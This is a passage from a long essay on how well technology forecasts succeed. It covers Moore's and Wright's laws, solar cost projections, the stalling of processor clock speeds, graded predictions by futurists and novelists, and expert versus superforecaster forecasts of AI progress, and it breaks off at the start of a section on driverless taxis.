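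Hydrogen is the clearest test, because physicists have known since about 1920 that turning it into helium would release a great deal of energy, several times more per kilogram than splitting uranium does. The United States exploded a large hydrogen bomb in 1952, but no fusion power station has yet sold electricity. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers had delivered to it, though far less than the lasers had drawn from the grid.

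## Cost curves for computer chips and solar panels

Computer chips and solar panels are the best evidence that a technology's direction can be forecast without knowing how it works inside. Both improved at a fairly steady rate for decades, and people who just extended the past trend often made better forecasts than specialists. But nobody could have foreseen nuclear energy by extending past trends in explosives.

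In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year. He predicted that this would continue until 1975, when a chip would hold 65,000. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" for a more general claim, that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = A e^(−mt)

Here t is the time in years, A is the cost at the start and m sets how fast the cost changes. The formula has no term specific to silicon, so it can describe the cost of beer as well as chips.

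In 1975, Moore used his detailed knowledge of silicon to correct his forecast. He separated past growth into the contributions of bigger chips, finer features and layouts that wasted less space. He thought designers had little wasted space left to recover, so he expected the doubling to slow to once every two years by about 1980. Starting from 65,000 components per chip in 1975, doubling every year gives about two billion by 1990, while doubling every two years gives about 12 million. The memory chips of 1990 held four million bits, which took a little over eight million components. An outsider who extended the 1965 trend of yearly doubling would have overestimated the count by a factor of more than two hundred.

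*The real cost of sequencing* points out that chip makers later used Moore's law to plan their research. Moore's law therefore became partly a target, which makes chips weaker evidence about technologies whose makers follow no common timetable.

The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright had proposed a different law in 1936, after studying what aeroplanes cost to build. He related cost to experience, meaning the total number that manufacturers had ever produced:

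cost = B x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, B is the cost of the first unit and w determines how quickly the cost falls as x grows. If w is 0.32, each doubling of x cuts the cost by about 20%, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80. If the thousandth unit costs $100, the two-thousandth costs about $80, the four-thousandth about $64 and the eight-thousandth about $51. Each further fall of 20% takes twice as much production as the one before.

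### Why the two laws nearly tie

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested both laws on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals, with 10 to 39 years of records for each. They used hindcasting, which means choosing a past date, fitting a formula only to data from before it and comparing the formula's forecasts with what happened next. They scored errors on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast of twice the true cost counted as much as a forecast of half.

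They tried six formulas in all. One of the others related cost only to each year's output, which would be correct if all the savings came from large factories. It did worse than the rest over short periods, which suggests that past production also matters. A formula that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. But some technologies were much harder to forecast than others, and these differences affected accuracy about ten times as much as the choice of formula. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

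Nagy and colleagues explain the near tie with an argument Sahal published in 1979. When cumulative production also grows exponentially, it can be written as x = C e^(rt). Solving for t and substituting the result into Moore's law makes cost proportional to x^(−m/r). This is Wright's law with w = m/r, so the two laws fit such data equally well.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) report in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that the logarithm of the price of solar panels fell by 0.121 a year, while the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.38, the same value of w that they found by comparing price with production directly. The table converts their estimates for solar panels and four other products into percentages.

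| Product | Fall in cost per year | Growth in cumulative production per year | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 44% |
| Solar panels | 11% | 37% | 23% |
| Beer (Japan) | 4% | 16% | 15% |
| Primary aluminium | 2% | 10% | 13% |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 4% | 43% | 5% |

Cumulative production tends to grow smoothly even when yearly production doesn't. If a factory halves its output in a slump, the total it has ever made still rises. Lafond and colleagues therefore had few cases in which forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law differed much. In their hindcasts on 51 technologies, they used the true figures for future production in the Wright's law forecasts, though a real forecaster would have to guess them. Those forecasts were still only slightly better than the ones from Moore's law.

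Because Wright's law and Moore's law forecast about equally well, their accuracy doesn't show whether higher production causes lower costs. People may learn by making things, but lower costs may also cause higher production, because cheaper products sell better. The direction of cause hardly matters to a forecaster who expects production to keep growing as before, but it matters a great deal to a government considering a subsidy for solar panels. If Wright's law describes a cause, buying more panels will make them cheaper sooner, whereas under Moore's law the price falls at the same rate whatever the government buys.

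### A solar forecast and its range

Forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they reach. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error typically grew by about 0.025 a year. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. They estimated that electricity from large solar plants costs about two-thirds as much, which implies 4 cents in 2020, with a range of 2 to 8. Large plants completed in 2020 averaged 5.7 cents, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency, which is above the central forecast but well within the range.

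Their method forecast from a line fitted to the whole record, and the latest price might not be on that line. Solar costs had risen for a few years before 2009, which put them above the line, so the forecast made an awkward, sharp drop back to it in its first year.

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Each new forecast starts from the latest cost. If a silicon shortage raises the price of solar panels by 10%, every later forecast is 10% higher than it would have been, because the model has no fixed trend line for the price to return to.

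The forecast becomes less certain over time for two reasons. If K is the typical size of a year's shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the record, then

variance of the error = K² (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the brackets reflects future shocks, which accumulate year by year. The second reflects error in the forecaster's estimate of the drift. If her estimate is off by one percentage point a year, her forecast will be off by about ten points after ten years, so this part of the error grows in proportion to time and its variance grows with the square of time. A longer record reduces the second term but not the first.

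A solar panel cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, before installation. Over the previous 33 years the logarithm of the price had fallen by an average of 0.10 a year, and K was 0.15. The central forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about 15 cents. The formula gives a variance of 0.58, so one standard deviation is 0.76, or a factor of about 2.1 in either direction.

Farmer and Lafond found that this range was too narrow, because bad years tended to follow bad years. Allowing for such persistent shocks raises the standard deviation to about 1.03, or a factor of 2.8. The price in 2030 then has about a two-in-three chance of being between 5 and 42 cents, and a 19-in-20 chance of being between 2 cents and $1.18. They estimate about a 5% chance that it will be no lower than in 2013.

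Farmer and Lafond tested how wide the range needed to be, though a range this wide may be of little use to a planner. They made 6,391 forecasts of past costs for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only six years of data for each forecast. The spread of the errors was close to what their model implied, partly because they had chosen the strength of the persistence to match those errors. Estimates from each technology's own record suggested much weaker persistence.

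By 2024 Chinese manufacturers were offering panels for about 10 cents a watt, less than the central forecast for 2030. Those were factory prices, lower than the worldwide averages in the forecast, and many of the manufacturers were losing money. Still, Farmer and Lafond had correctly forecast that prices would fall and, if anything, had underestimated how fast. They made their forecast with "no direct information about the underlying technology-specific stories".

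They also extrapolated the use of solar energy, though they warned that they had no good estimate of the error. If past growth continued, solar energy could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. An International Energy Agency scenario that favoured renewables had solar panels supplying 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Solar panels supplied about 7% of electricity in 2024 and a much smaller share of all energy. The extrapolation is almost certainly far too high, and the Agency's scenario is probably too low.

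### Curves against specialists

Researchers often get specialists' forecasts through expert elicitation, asking each expert for a range of future costs with probabilities attached. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests such forecasts, and ones from Moore's and Wright's laws, against the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The ranges from the laws contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. For 2030 costs, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than those from the laws.

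According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the curves gave the closer central forecasts for five of the six technologies. But both methods forecast costs that were too high for five of the six. Meng and colleagues warned against generalising from so few cases. The forecasts reached at most ten years ahead, and the six technologies aren't independent tests because their progress was correlated.

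Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note more generally, in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, that actual values too often fall outside the ranges experts give. Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy costs, suggested to Quartz that experts might be "laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years, although the cost of solar panels had already fallen that much in a decade. If he is right, some experts forecast badly because they worried about their reputations, and teaching them more about solar cells would not have helped.

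Modellers who plan whole energy systems did even worse. For *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, that is a fall of about 80% rather than 23%. More recently, *Clean technology cost projections* reported that many projections were still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

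Specialists have sometimes underestimated costs, as they did for American nuclear reactors. The price record would have helped correct that error too, since it showed costs rising.

But a new technology has no price record, and engineers' knowledge can help forecasters make up for that. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert et al., 2024) describes one method. The researchers asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much each site needed its own design, rather than asking about future costs. They then used learning rates from older technologies with similar ratings. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power (which uses mirrors to collect heat), the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%.

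A forecaster also needs some engineering knowledge to decide what counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning* examines this problem for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Suppose the world has 10 gigawatts of electrolysers, of which 1 gigawatt is a new type, and each doubling of experience cuts costs by 20%. Companies then build 9 more gigawatts of the new type. If makers learn only from the new type, experience grows from 1 to 10 gigawatts and its cost falls by 52%. If they learn from all types, experience grows from 10 to 19 gigawatts and the cost falls by 19%. A forecaster can't choose between these estimates without knowing which parts and methods the types share.

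The learning rate can change as well. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of reaching orbit has followed Wright's law closely, but with faster learning since about 2010. Its central forecast is that the cost will fall from about $3,800 a kilogram today to $300 in 2040 if the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year. If cumulative mass grows at that rate too, the cost must fall by about 60% with each doubling of cumulative mass, far more than for solar panels. An extrapolation made before 2010 would have missed the faster learning, and extrapolating to 2040 now requires assuming that it will last.

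### When processors stopped getting faster

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out how shrinking a transistor affects its speed and power use. If engineers cut its dimensions and voltage to 0.7 times their old values, it switches about 1.4 times as fast, uses about half the power and takes up about half the area. Power per square millimetre stays the same, so a chip full of smaller transistors can run faster without getting hotter. This rule, called Dennard scaling, helped chip makers raise processor speeds for three decades.

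Shrinking transistors lets a chip run faster without getting hotter only if the voltage keeps falling, and at very low voltages transistors leak current even when they are switched off. If engineers shrink a transistor to 0.7 of its size and run it 1.4 times as fast at the same voltage, it uses as much power as before. Twice as many transistors now fit into the same area, so the chip produces twice as much heat per square millimetre. The clock speeds of ordinary processors stalled at between 3 and 4 gigahertz in about 2004 and have risen only slowly since, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. A forecaster could not have told from charts of the two trends alone which would continue.

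The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this kind of mistake. He had charted how much computing power $1,000 would buy over the twentieth century, and in 2001 he argued that the exponential growth was itself speeding up exponentially. Chip makers had recently been beating their own published timetable, which gave the idea some support. But many engineers expected the acceleration to be temporary and knew that Dennard scaling would soon end. In February 2001, Patrick Gelsinger of Intel warned a conference that, if trends continued, processors would produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor by about 2005.

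Kurzweil's ten-year forecast of computing power was more accurate than his twenty-year forecast. In 1999 he predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations a second in 2009, and 20,000 trillion in 2019. The first forecast was right if we count graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once and so depend less on clock speed. The second was too high by a factor of hundreds, since a $1,000 graphics card in 2019 performed about 13 trillion ordinary calculations a second, or roughly 100 trillion at low precision.

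Engineers did not reliably foresee the problem either. In the industry's 2001 roadmap, specialists from many companies still forecast clock speeds above 11 gigahertz by 2010. Engineers also repeatedly expected transistors to stop shrinking sooner than they did. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology calculated that a square centimetre of silicon might hold up to 100 million transistors. That was a bold forecast at the time, but the densest chips now hold more than ten billion. In 1999 Paul Packan of Intel wrote in *Science* that there were no known solutions to several problems the industry would soon face. Within eight years Intel was selling chips with stretched silicon, which carries current faster, and a new insulating material that leaks less.

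*The real cost of sequencing* describes Moore's law as the sum of many S-curves, one for each innovation. Hoeneisen and Mead calculated a limit for the kind of transistor they knew, but later engineers changed its materials and shape. Even so, progress in packing transistors together has slowed since about 2015, and a prediction that Moore's law is ending will eventually be correct if specialists keep making it.

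### Technologies that left no curve

Nagy and colleagues could include only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of published figures for both cost and production. Few people compile such figures for a product that fails after three years, so the database includes beer and aluminium but omits failed products such as the Rocket Belt.

Suppose companies introduce 100 new technologies, and 30 last long enough to enter a database, where their costs halve in ten years on average. If the next invention is like these 100, a forecaster who uses that average to predict that its cost will halve is ignoring a 70% chance that it will disappear first. The problem is less serious for a technology with a long record. By 2013, solar panels had been getting cheaper for more than 50 years, so a forecaster could be fairly confident that they would survive.

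Farmer and Lafond narrowed their sample further, from 66 technologies to 53, by dropping those that had shown no clear improvement, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. They judged improvement from each technology's full record, which a forecaster working partway through that period would not have had. They also repeated their tests on random halves of the 53 and got similar results. This shows that no small group of technologies was responsible for the findings, but it doesn't test the effect of dropping the other 13, because every half came from the same selected set.

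Lafond and colleagues say their data probably have "a strong sample bias", because they came from experience curves that other researchers had already published. They suspect the same bias in the early studies that made a 20% fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production the familiar figure. In their table, the fall ranges from 5% for Danish wind turbines to more than 80% for American milk and cars, though the milk and car figures depend heavily on a guess about production before the records began.

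## Whether technical experts forecast technology better

Energy specialists made less accurate forecasts than simple cost curves, but these curves require past prices, and most published predictions about technology concern things that had none. Several researchers have graded old predictions of all kinds, partly to find out whether people who knew the engineering were more accurate than people who didn't.

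*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or seemed to be coming true. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular field. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

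Armstrong (1980), in *The Seer-Sucker Theory*, interprets Wise's result a little differently. He puts Wise's sample at 1,556 predictions and says people with experience in the relevant field seemed to do slightly better than outsiders. On either interpretation the advantage was small, and a sample of that size would very likely have shown a large one. If experts had made half the predictions, and the predictions were independent, chance alone would rarely have produced a gap of more than 5 percentage points between the success rates of experts and non-experts.

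But experts may have attempted harder predictions. Suppose an engineer in 1900 predicts that the first successful aeroplane will have two wings and a petrol engine, while a journalist predicts only that people will fly. If each is right about half the time on predictions like these, the engineer knows more, but both get the same score when only correct predictions are counted.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye et al. (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the distance into the future made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts, but experts predicted the most events that did occur. Fye et al. concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. This fits the case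 of RAND's engineers, who could show that a satellite was possible but not when it would fly.

Forecasters choose their methods to suit their subjects, which weakens the comparison. The quantitative forecasts were probably about more mature technologies, whose dates are easier to predict. Fye et al. also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data.

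Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had already suggested an explanation. He graded 100 forecasts from the 1967 book *The Year 2000*, in which Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener listed innovations they considered very likely. He judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. The share was about 80% in computers and communication and below about 50% in every other field. Computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, and Albright thinks those trends made accurate long-range forecasts possible. Kahn and Wiener made all 100 forecasts together, so differences in general forecasting skill can't explain the gap between fields.

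The grading was fairly strict. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) describes how eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds rated each forecast from 1 (remarkable, and it happened) to 5 (what were they thinking?). About 45 forecasts passed by averaging 2 or lower. A forecast could fail even if most judges thought it had come true. For example, five ratings of 2 (a good prediction that had come true) and three of 3 ("not yet") gave a failing average of 2.4. The best-rated forecasts included pervasive business use of computers and television broadcast from satellites straight to homes. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

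Muehlhauser points out that nobody in 1967 asked other people to forecast the same 100 innovations, so we can't tell whether 45% was good. But Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. They also gave odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%, for innovations on a separate "less likely" list, so they presumably thought each item on the main list was likelier than that. Their record is very poor for forecasts made with that much confidence, though it would be respectable for bold guesses.

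### How much expertise is enough

Armstrong, who also helped devise the procedure in which experts rate past cases for similarity, made the much broader claim that expertise "beyond a minimal level" has little value in forecasting change. He advised readers to hire the cheapest expert they could find.

The minimal level of expertise matters to his argument. In one study he cites, psychologists with doctorates, trainees and undergraduates listened to ten-minute interviews with three clients and predicted how each client would answer personality tests. The psychologists did no better than the trainees, but both groups did better than the undergraduates. Much of his other evidence comes from finance. A *Wall Street Journal* editor famous for his forecasts predicted 90 changes in the stock market between 1902 and 1929 and got 45 right.

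How well experts forecast share prices is a poor guide to how well they forecast technology. When experts learn that a share is worth more, they buy it and the price rises, so their knowledge soon stops being useful for forecasting. Technical knowledge, such as a metal's melting point, stays useful because learning it doesn't change the fact. Apart from Wise, the most relevant evidence Armstrong cites is a 1950 study by Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick, in which 26 experts forecast 123 events in the social and natural sciences. Expertise had a small but statistically significant relation to accuracy. Armstrong admits that his theory may not hold in every field.

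A list by the psychologist James Shanteau gives a better idea of where it might hold. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Stuart Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reproduces the list. Experts tend to judge well when a task concerns things, repeats itself and gives them feedback, and badly when it concerns people's behaviour, happens only once and gives no feedback. An engineer who predicts how a new alloy will behave learns within weeks whether she was right. If she predicts what aircraft will look like in thirty years, she has to wait that long to find out, and the answer also depends on what passengers want.

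J. Scott Armstrong never says what the minimal level of expertise would be for technology. School physics was enough to dismiss the Rocket Belt, while the engine specialists who rejected the jet knew far more and were wrong. Armstrong suspects that experts are especially prone to look only for evidence that supports their views. In one experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sequences. Most people guessed something like "add two" and tried only sequences that fitted their guess. The rule was any three rising numbers, and only about a quarter found it. When other researchers gave the same problem to physical scientists, the scientists were as reluctant as psychologists to test sequences that might prove them wrong.

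### Novelists, futurists and programmers

In 2022 two writers looked at the record of popular predictions and disagreed about how good it was. One was Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had produced several long-range forecasts about AI. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he wanted to know whether such forecasts deserved to be taken seriously, so he asked a small firm, Arb Research, to grade the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for correct predictions.

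Arb went through 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction. It graded each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, excluding ambiguous cases and near misses. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Writer | All predictions right | Technology only | Difficult only |
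|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

The remaining predictions concerned how technology would affect the economy or culture. Asimov got 32% of these right, Clarke 40% and Heinlein 19%, calculated by subtracting the technology column from the totals. All three forecast technology better than its effects, as did the Americans Wise studied. All three had some technical training. Heinlein, a former US Navy engineer, did worst, but three people are far too few to show anything about engineers.

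Karnofsky thought the results were fine, though he admitted that he had no numerical standard for "fine". Asimov impressed him most. In 1964, Asimov wrote that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their telephone screens to study documents and photographs. But he also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road.

The programmer Dan Luu was much less impressed by futurists. He started with Wikipedia's list of them and found most of their predictions too vague or too distant to grade. Of the futurists he could score, Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% in the part of his book that Luu read, and the business writer Patrick Dixon got 10%. Luu then looked for people with better records. Steve Yegge, a programmer who worked at Amazon and Google, scored 4.5 out of 9, or 50%, on his 2004 predictions.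 Luu also admired 1990s memos by Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives, but they contained too few dates for him to score.

Luu concluded that the good predictors knew their subjects deeply, while the futurists knew theirs only superficially. Dixon, for example, correctly foresaw in 1998 that telephone lines would get cheaper, and concluded that homes would have a great many of them. He also thought phone companies would stop tracking individual calls because tracking would cost too much relative to the calls. A little engineering knowledge is enough to see that this was wrong, since a record of who called whom, when and for how long takes about 100 bytes, while a minute of ordinary digital telephone speech takes about 480,000.

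The comparison between the two groups is weaker than the one between Dixon's predictions and the facts, because Luu chose the second group from memory. If 1,000 programmers each publish nine predictions, and each prediction has a 20% chance of coming true, about 20 programmers will get five or more right by luck, and people are likely to remember those 20. Luu acknowledges this problem but replies that Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him, often for the reasons Yegge had given. That is a reasonable defence, but Luu sampled the later predictions rather than scoring them all. Yegge was also predicting mostly five to ten years ahead.

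Some of Luu's own examples count against technical knowledge as the explanation. Kaku is a research physicist who said he had interviewed more than 150 scientists. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft after Gates, had information as good as Gates's but said there was no chance that the iPhone would get a significant share of the market. Insiders also know things that aren't about engineering. When Luu joined Google in 2013, the company's own data made the importance of mobile phones obvious, while many start-ups took several more years to see it. Google's staff had better data on what people were doing with their phones, which would have helped even a forecaster who had no idea how a phone worked.

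### Grading Kurzweil

A forecaster's score also depends heavily on who grades the predictions. Kurzweil counted 127 of his 147 predictions (86%) as correct or essentially correct. Armstrong and his co-authors asked nine volunteers to judge 172 statements about 2009 from a book Kurzweil published in 1999, and allowed until 2011 for each to come true. The volunteers rated a statement true or weakly true in 42% of their judgements, and true in 27%. Luu's 7% comes from a different list and a stricter reading.

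Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. Volunteers graded them false or weakly false almost three times as often as true or weakly true. Luu objected to counting grades this way because the volunteers had not all graded the same predictions. When he averaged the grades for each of the 105 predictions, only three rounded to "true". A reader who reworked the data in reply found six using the median grade for each prediction, and 14 using the most common grade.

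Luu made a similar complaint about the novelists. He thinks a near miss is a miss, and that Karnofsky made their record look better by dropping such cases. If every near miss and ambiguous case counts as wrong, Asimov falls to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. Luu also would not have graded some predictions that Arb marked right, such as statements that something "may well" happen. Readers replied that a fifty-year forecast that comes true a year late is wrong in a very different way from one that never comes true. One also found it odd to criticise futurists for being too certain while throwing out every prediction that expressed doubt.

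Luu's strict grading suits a planner who will act on a forecast's exact wording, while Karnofsky's lenient grading suits someone asking only whether the future can be predicted at all. But the gap between Kurzweil's 7% and Yegge's 50% can't show how much engineering knowledge helps, because the two were answering different questions.

### Dates for AI, and Dreyfus

People forecasting human-level AI have at least been answering roughly the same question. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 forecasts, made between 1950 and 2012, of when it would arrive. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' dates and 27 years for non-experts'. More than a third of all the forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made, and experts followed this pattern as much as non-experts did.

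Two groups' forecasts can be equally spread out and still differ in accuracy, because one group's average may be closer to the right date. But the spread sets a minimum error. If a group's dates have a standard deviation of 26 years, its root-mean-square error is at least 26 years, whatever the right date turns out to be. The experts as a group therefore had little idea when human-level AI would come, even if a few of them guessed well.

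Armstrong and colleagues also compared two early forecasts about what AI could do. In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three others proposed a summer study of AI at Dartmouth College. The group included Claude Shannon, who had founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed a commercial computer for IBM. They thought that ten people might, in two months, make a significant advance towards machines that used language, formed concepts or improved themselves. Nobody knew more about the subject, and Armstrong and colleagues think this forecast would have seemed the most reliable one available, but it was far too optimistic.

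Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, attacked the field in *Alchemy and AI*, a paper for RAND. AI researchers had repeatedly started with a success, made large claims and then run into unexpected difficulties. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade in the same way, and that good chess programs were a long way off. This was an outside view, but he also argued that computers would struggle to understand ambiguous language and recognise objects, because people do both by using context, without consciously following rules. In a well-known example of the time, anyone who hears that a toy box was in the pen knows that the pen must be a playpen.

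Researchers struggled with these problems for decades, so Dreyfus was right, and largely for the right reasons. But he also wrote that "the boundary may be near", and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought researchers would eventually have to consider machines that were not digital. A digital computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and digital computers now routinely handle ambiguous sentences. Dreyfus, like Newcomb and Rutherford, wrongly extended a sound criticism of existing methods to methods nobody had invented yet.

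Dreyfus knew little about engineering, but he knew a lot about human thought and had read the AI research closely. That may be roughly what J. Scott Armstrong meant by a minimal level of expertise. Still, people remember Dreyfus because he turned out to be partly right. Stuart Armstrong and his co-authors say that most outsiders' predictions are wrong, and that a reader in 1965 had little reason to pick Dreyfus's.

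### The same questions for everyone

A fairer test would ask specialists and generalists the same questions and compare their accuracy once the outcomes were known. The Forecasting Research Institute began one in 2022 with 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

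Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of participants. This roughly fits Armstrong's theory that some knowledge helps a lot and more adds little, although superforecasters are also skilled at forecasting. Individual specialists and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so using the median would have helped much more than choosing specialists over superforecasters.

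The two groups did differ on AI. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the progress that occurred on three tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
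| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Averaged over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster would give about a 50% chance to results at least as good as those that occur. Both groups were well below that, and the superforecasters were much further below. But four results in one fast-moving field aren't independent, so a single surprise about AI could account for all of them.

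The specialists may have done better on AI because they were more hopeful about their own fields, rather than because they understood how the models worked. They also expected more progress than the superforecasters on the climate questions, and there it made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and specialists 600,000.

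### Too slow and too fast

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger panel about AI every month. Its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. If engineering knowledge favored a particular forecast, the computer scientists' forecasts would probably differ from the others, although similar forecasts could all be equally good or equally bad.

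Some early results suggest that the panel has been too cautious. In late 2025, the median expert forecast that the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

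The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader commented that the hard section had only 15 problems, so the 33% result means five problems and the 14% forecast means about two. When the institute asked the question, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A difference of three problems is enough to show that the median expert's forecast was too low, but not to show how far off it would be on a longer test.

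A later, broader comparison also found that experts forecast better. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had done better but were still too slow. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. He had an interest in finding that progress was fast, because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, but the tournament had ranked superforecasters and specialists in the same order.

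Other specialists predicted faster progress than occurred. In 2025 a group of forecasters, most of them specialists in AI, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with many measurable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of those forecasters, graded their own predictions for 2025, which they had published beforehand. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a change expected to take a year would take about 18 months. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the figure to about 75%, or 16 months for the same change.

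Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive cannot be scored yet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047, assuming human-level AI arrives before 2100. The superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts, the reverse of the pattern in the tournament.

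The leaders of AI companies came closest in Todd's comparison. They were slightly too optimistic, and things they had promised within six months generally took six to 18 months. They could consult engineers, but they had also seen how unreleased models performed, which gave them more recent performance data than anyone outside had. Raising money also gave them a reason to sound optimistic, and because progress surprised nearly everyone in that period, optimism would have improved their scores whatever they knew.

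## Driverless cars and the forecasts of their builders

Most of the dates announced by the people who built driverless cars have now passed. Like the heads of AI companies, these builders could consult their own engineers and needed to raise money. Their cars also depend on machine learning. Engineers train the software on examples until it can recognise objects on the road and predict how they will move, rather than writing a rule for every cyclist and traffic cone.

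Driverless cars now work as taxis. Waymo, which began in 2009 as a Google project, operates in 15 American metropolitan areas and gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, by its own figures (UA.News, *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*). In California, where it has to report to a regulator, it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo doesn't publish the exact size of its fleet, but Bloomberg's minimum estimates for each city add up to about 3,600 cars (listed in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*), in a country with some 280 million vehicles.

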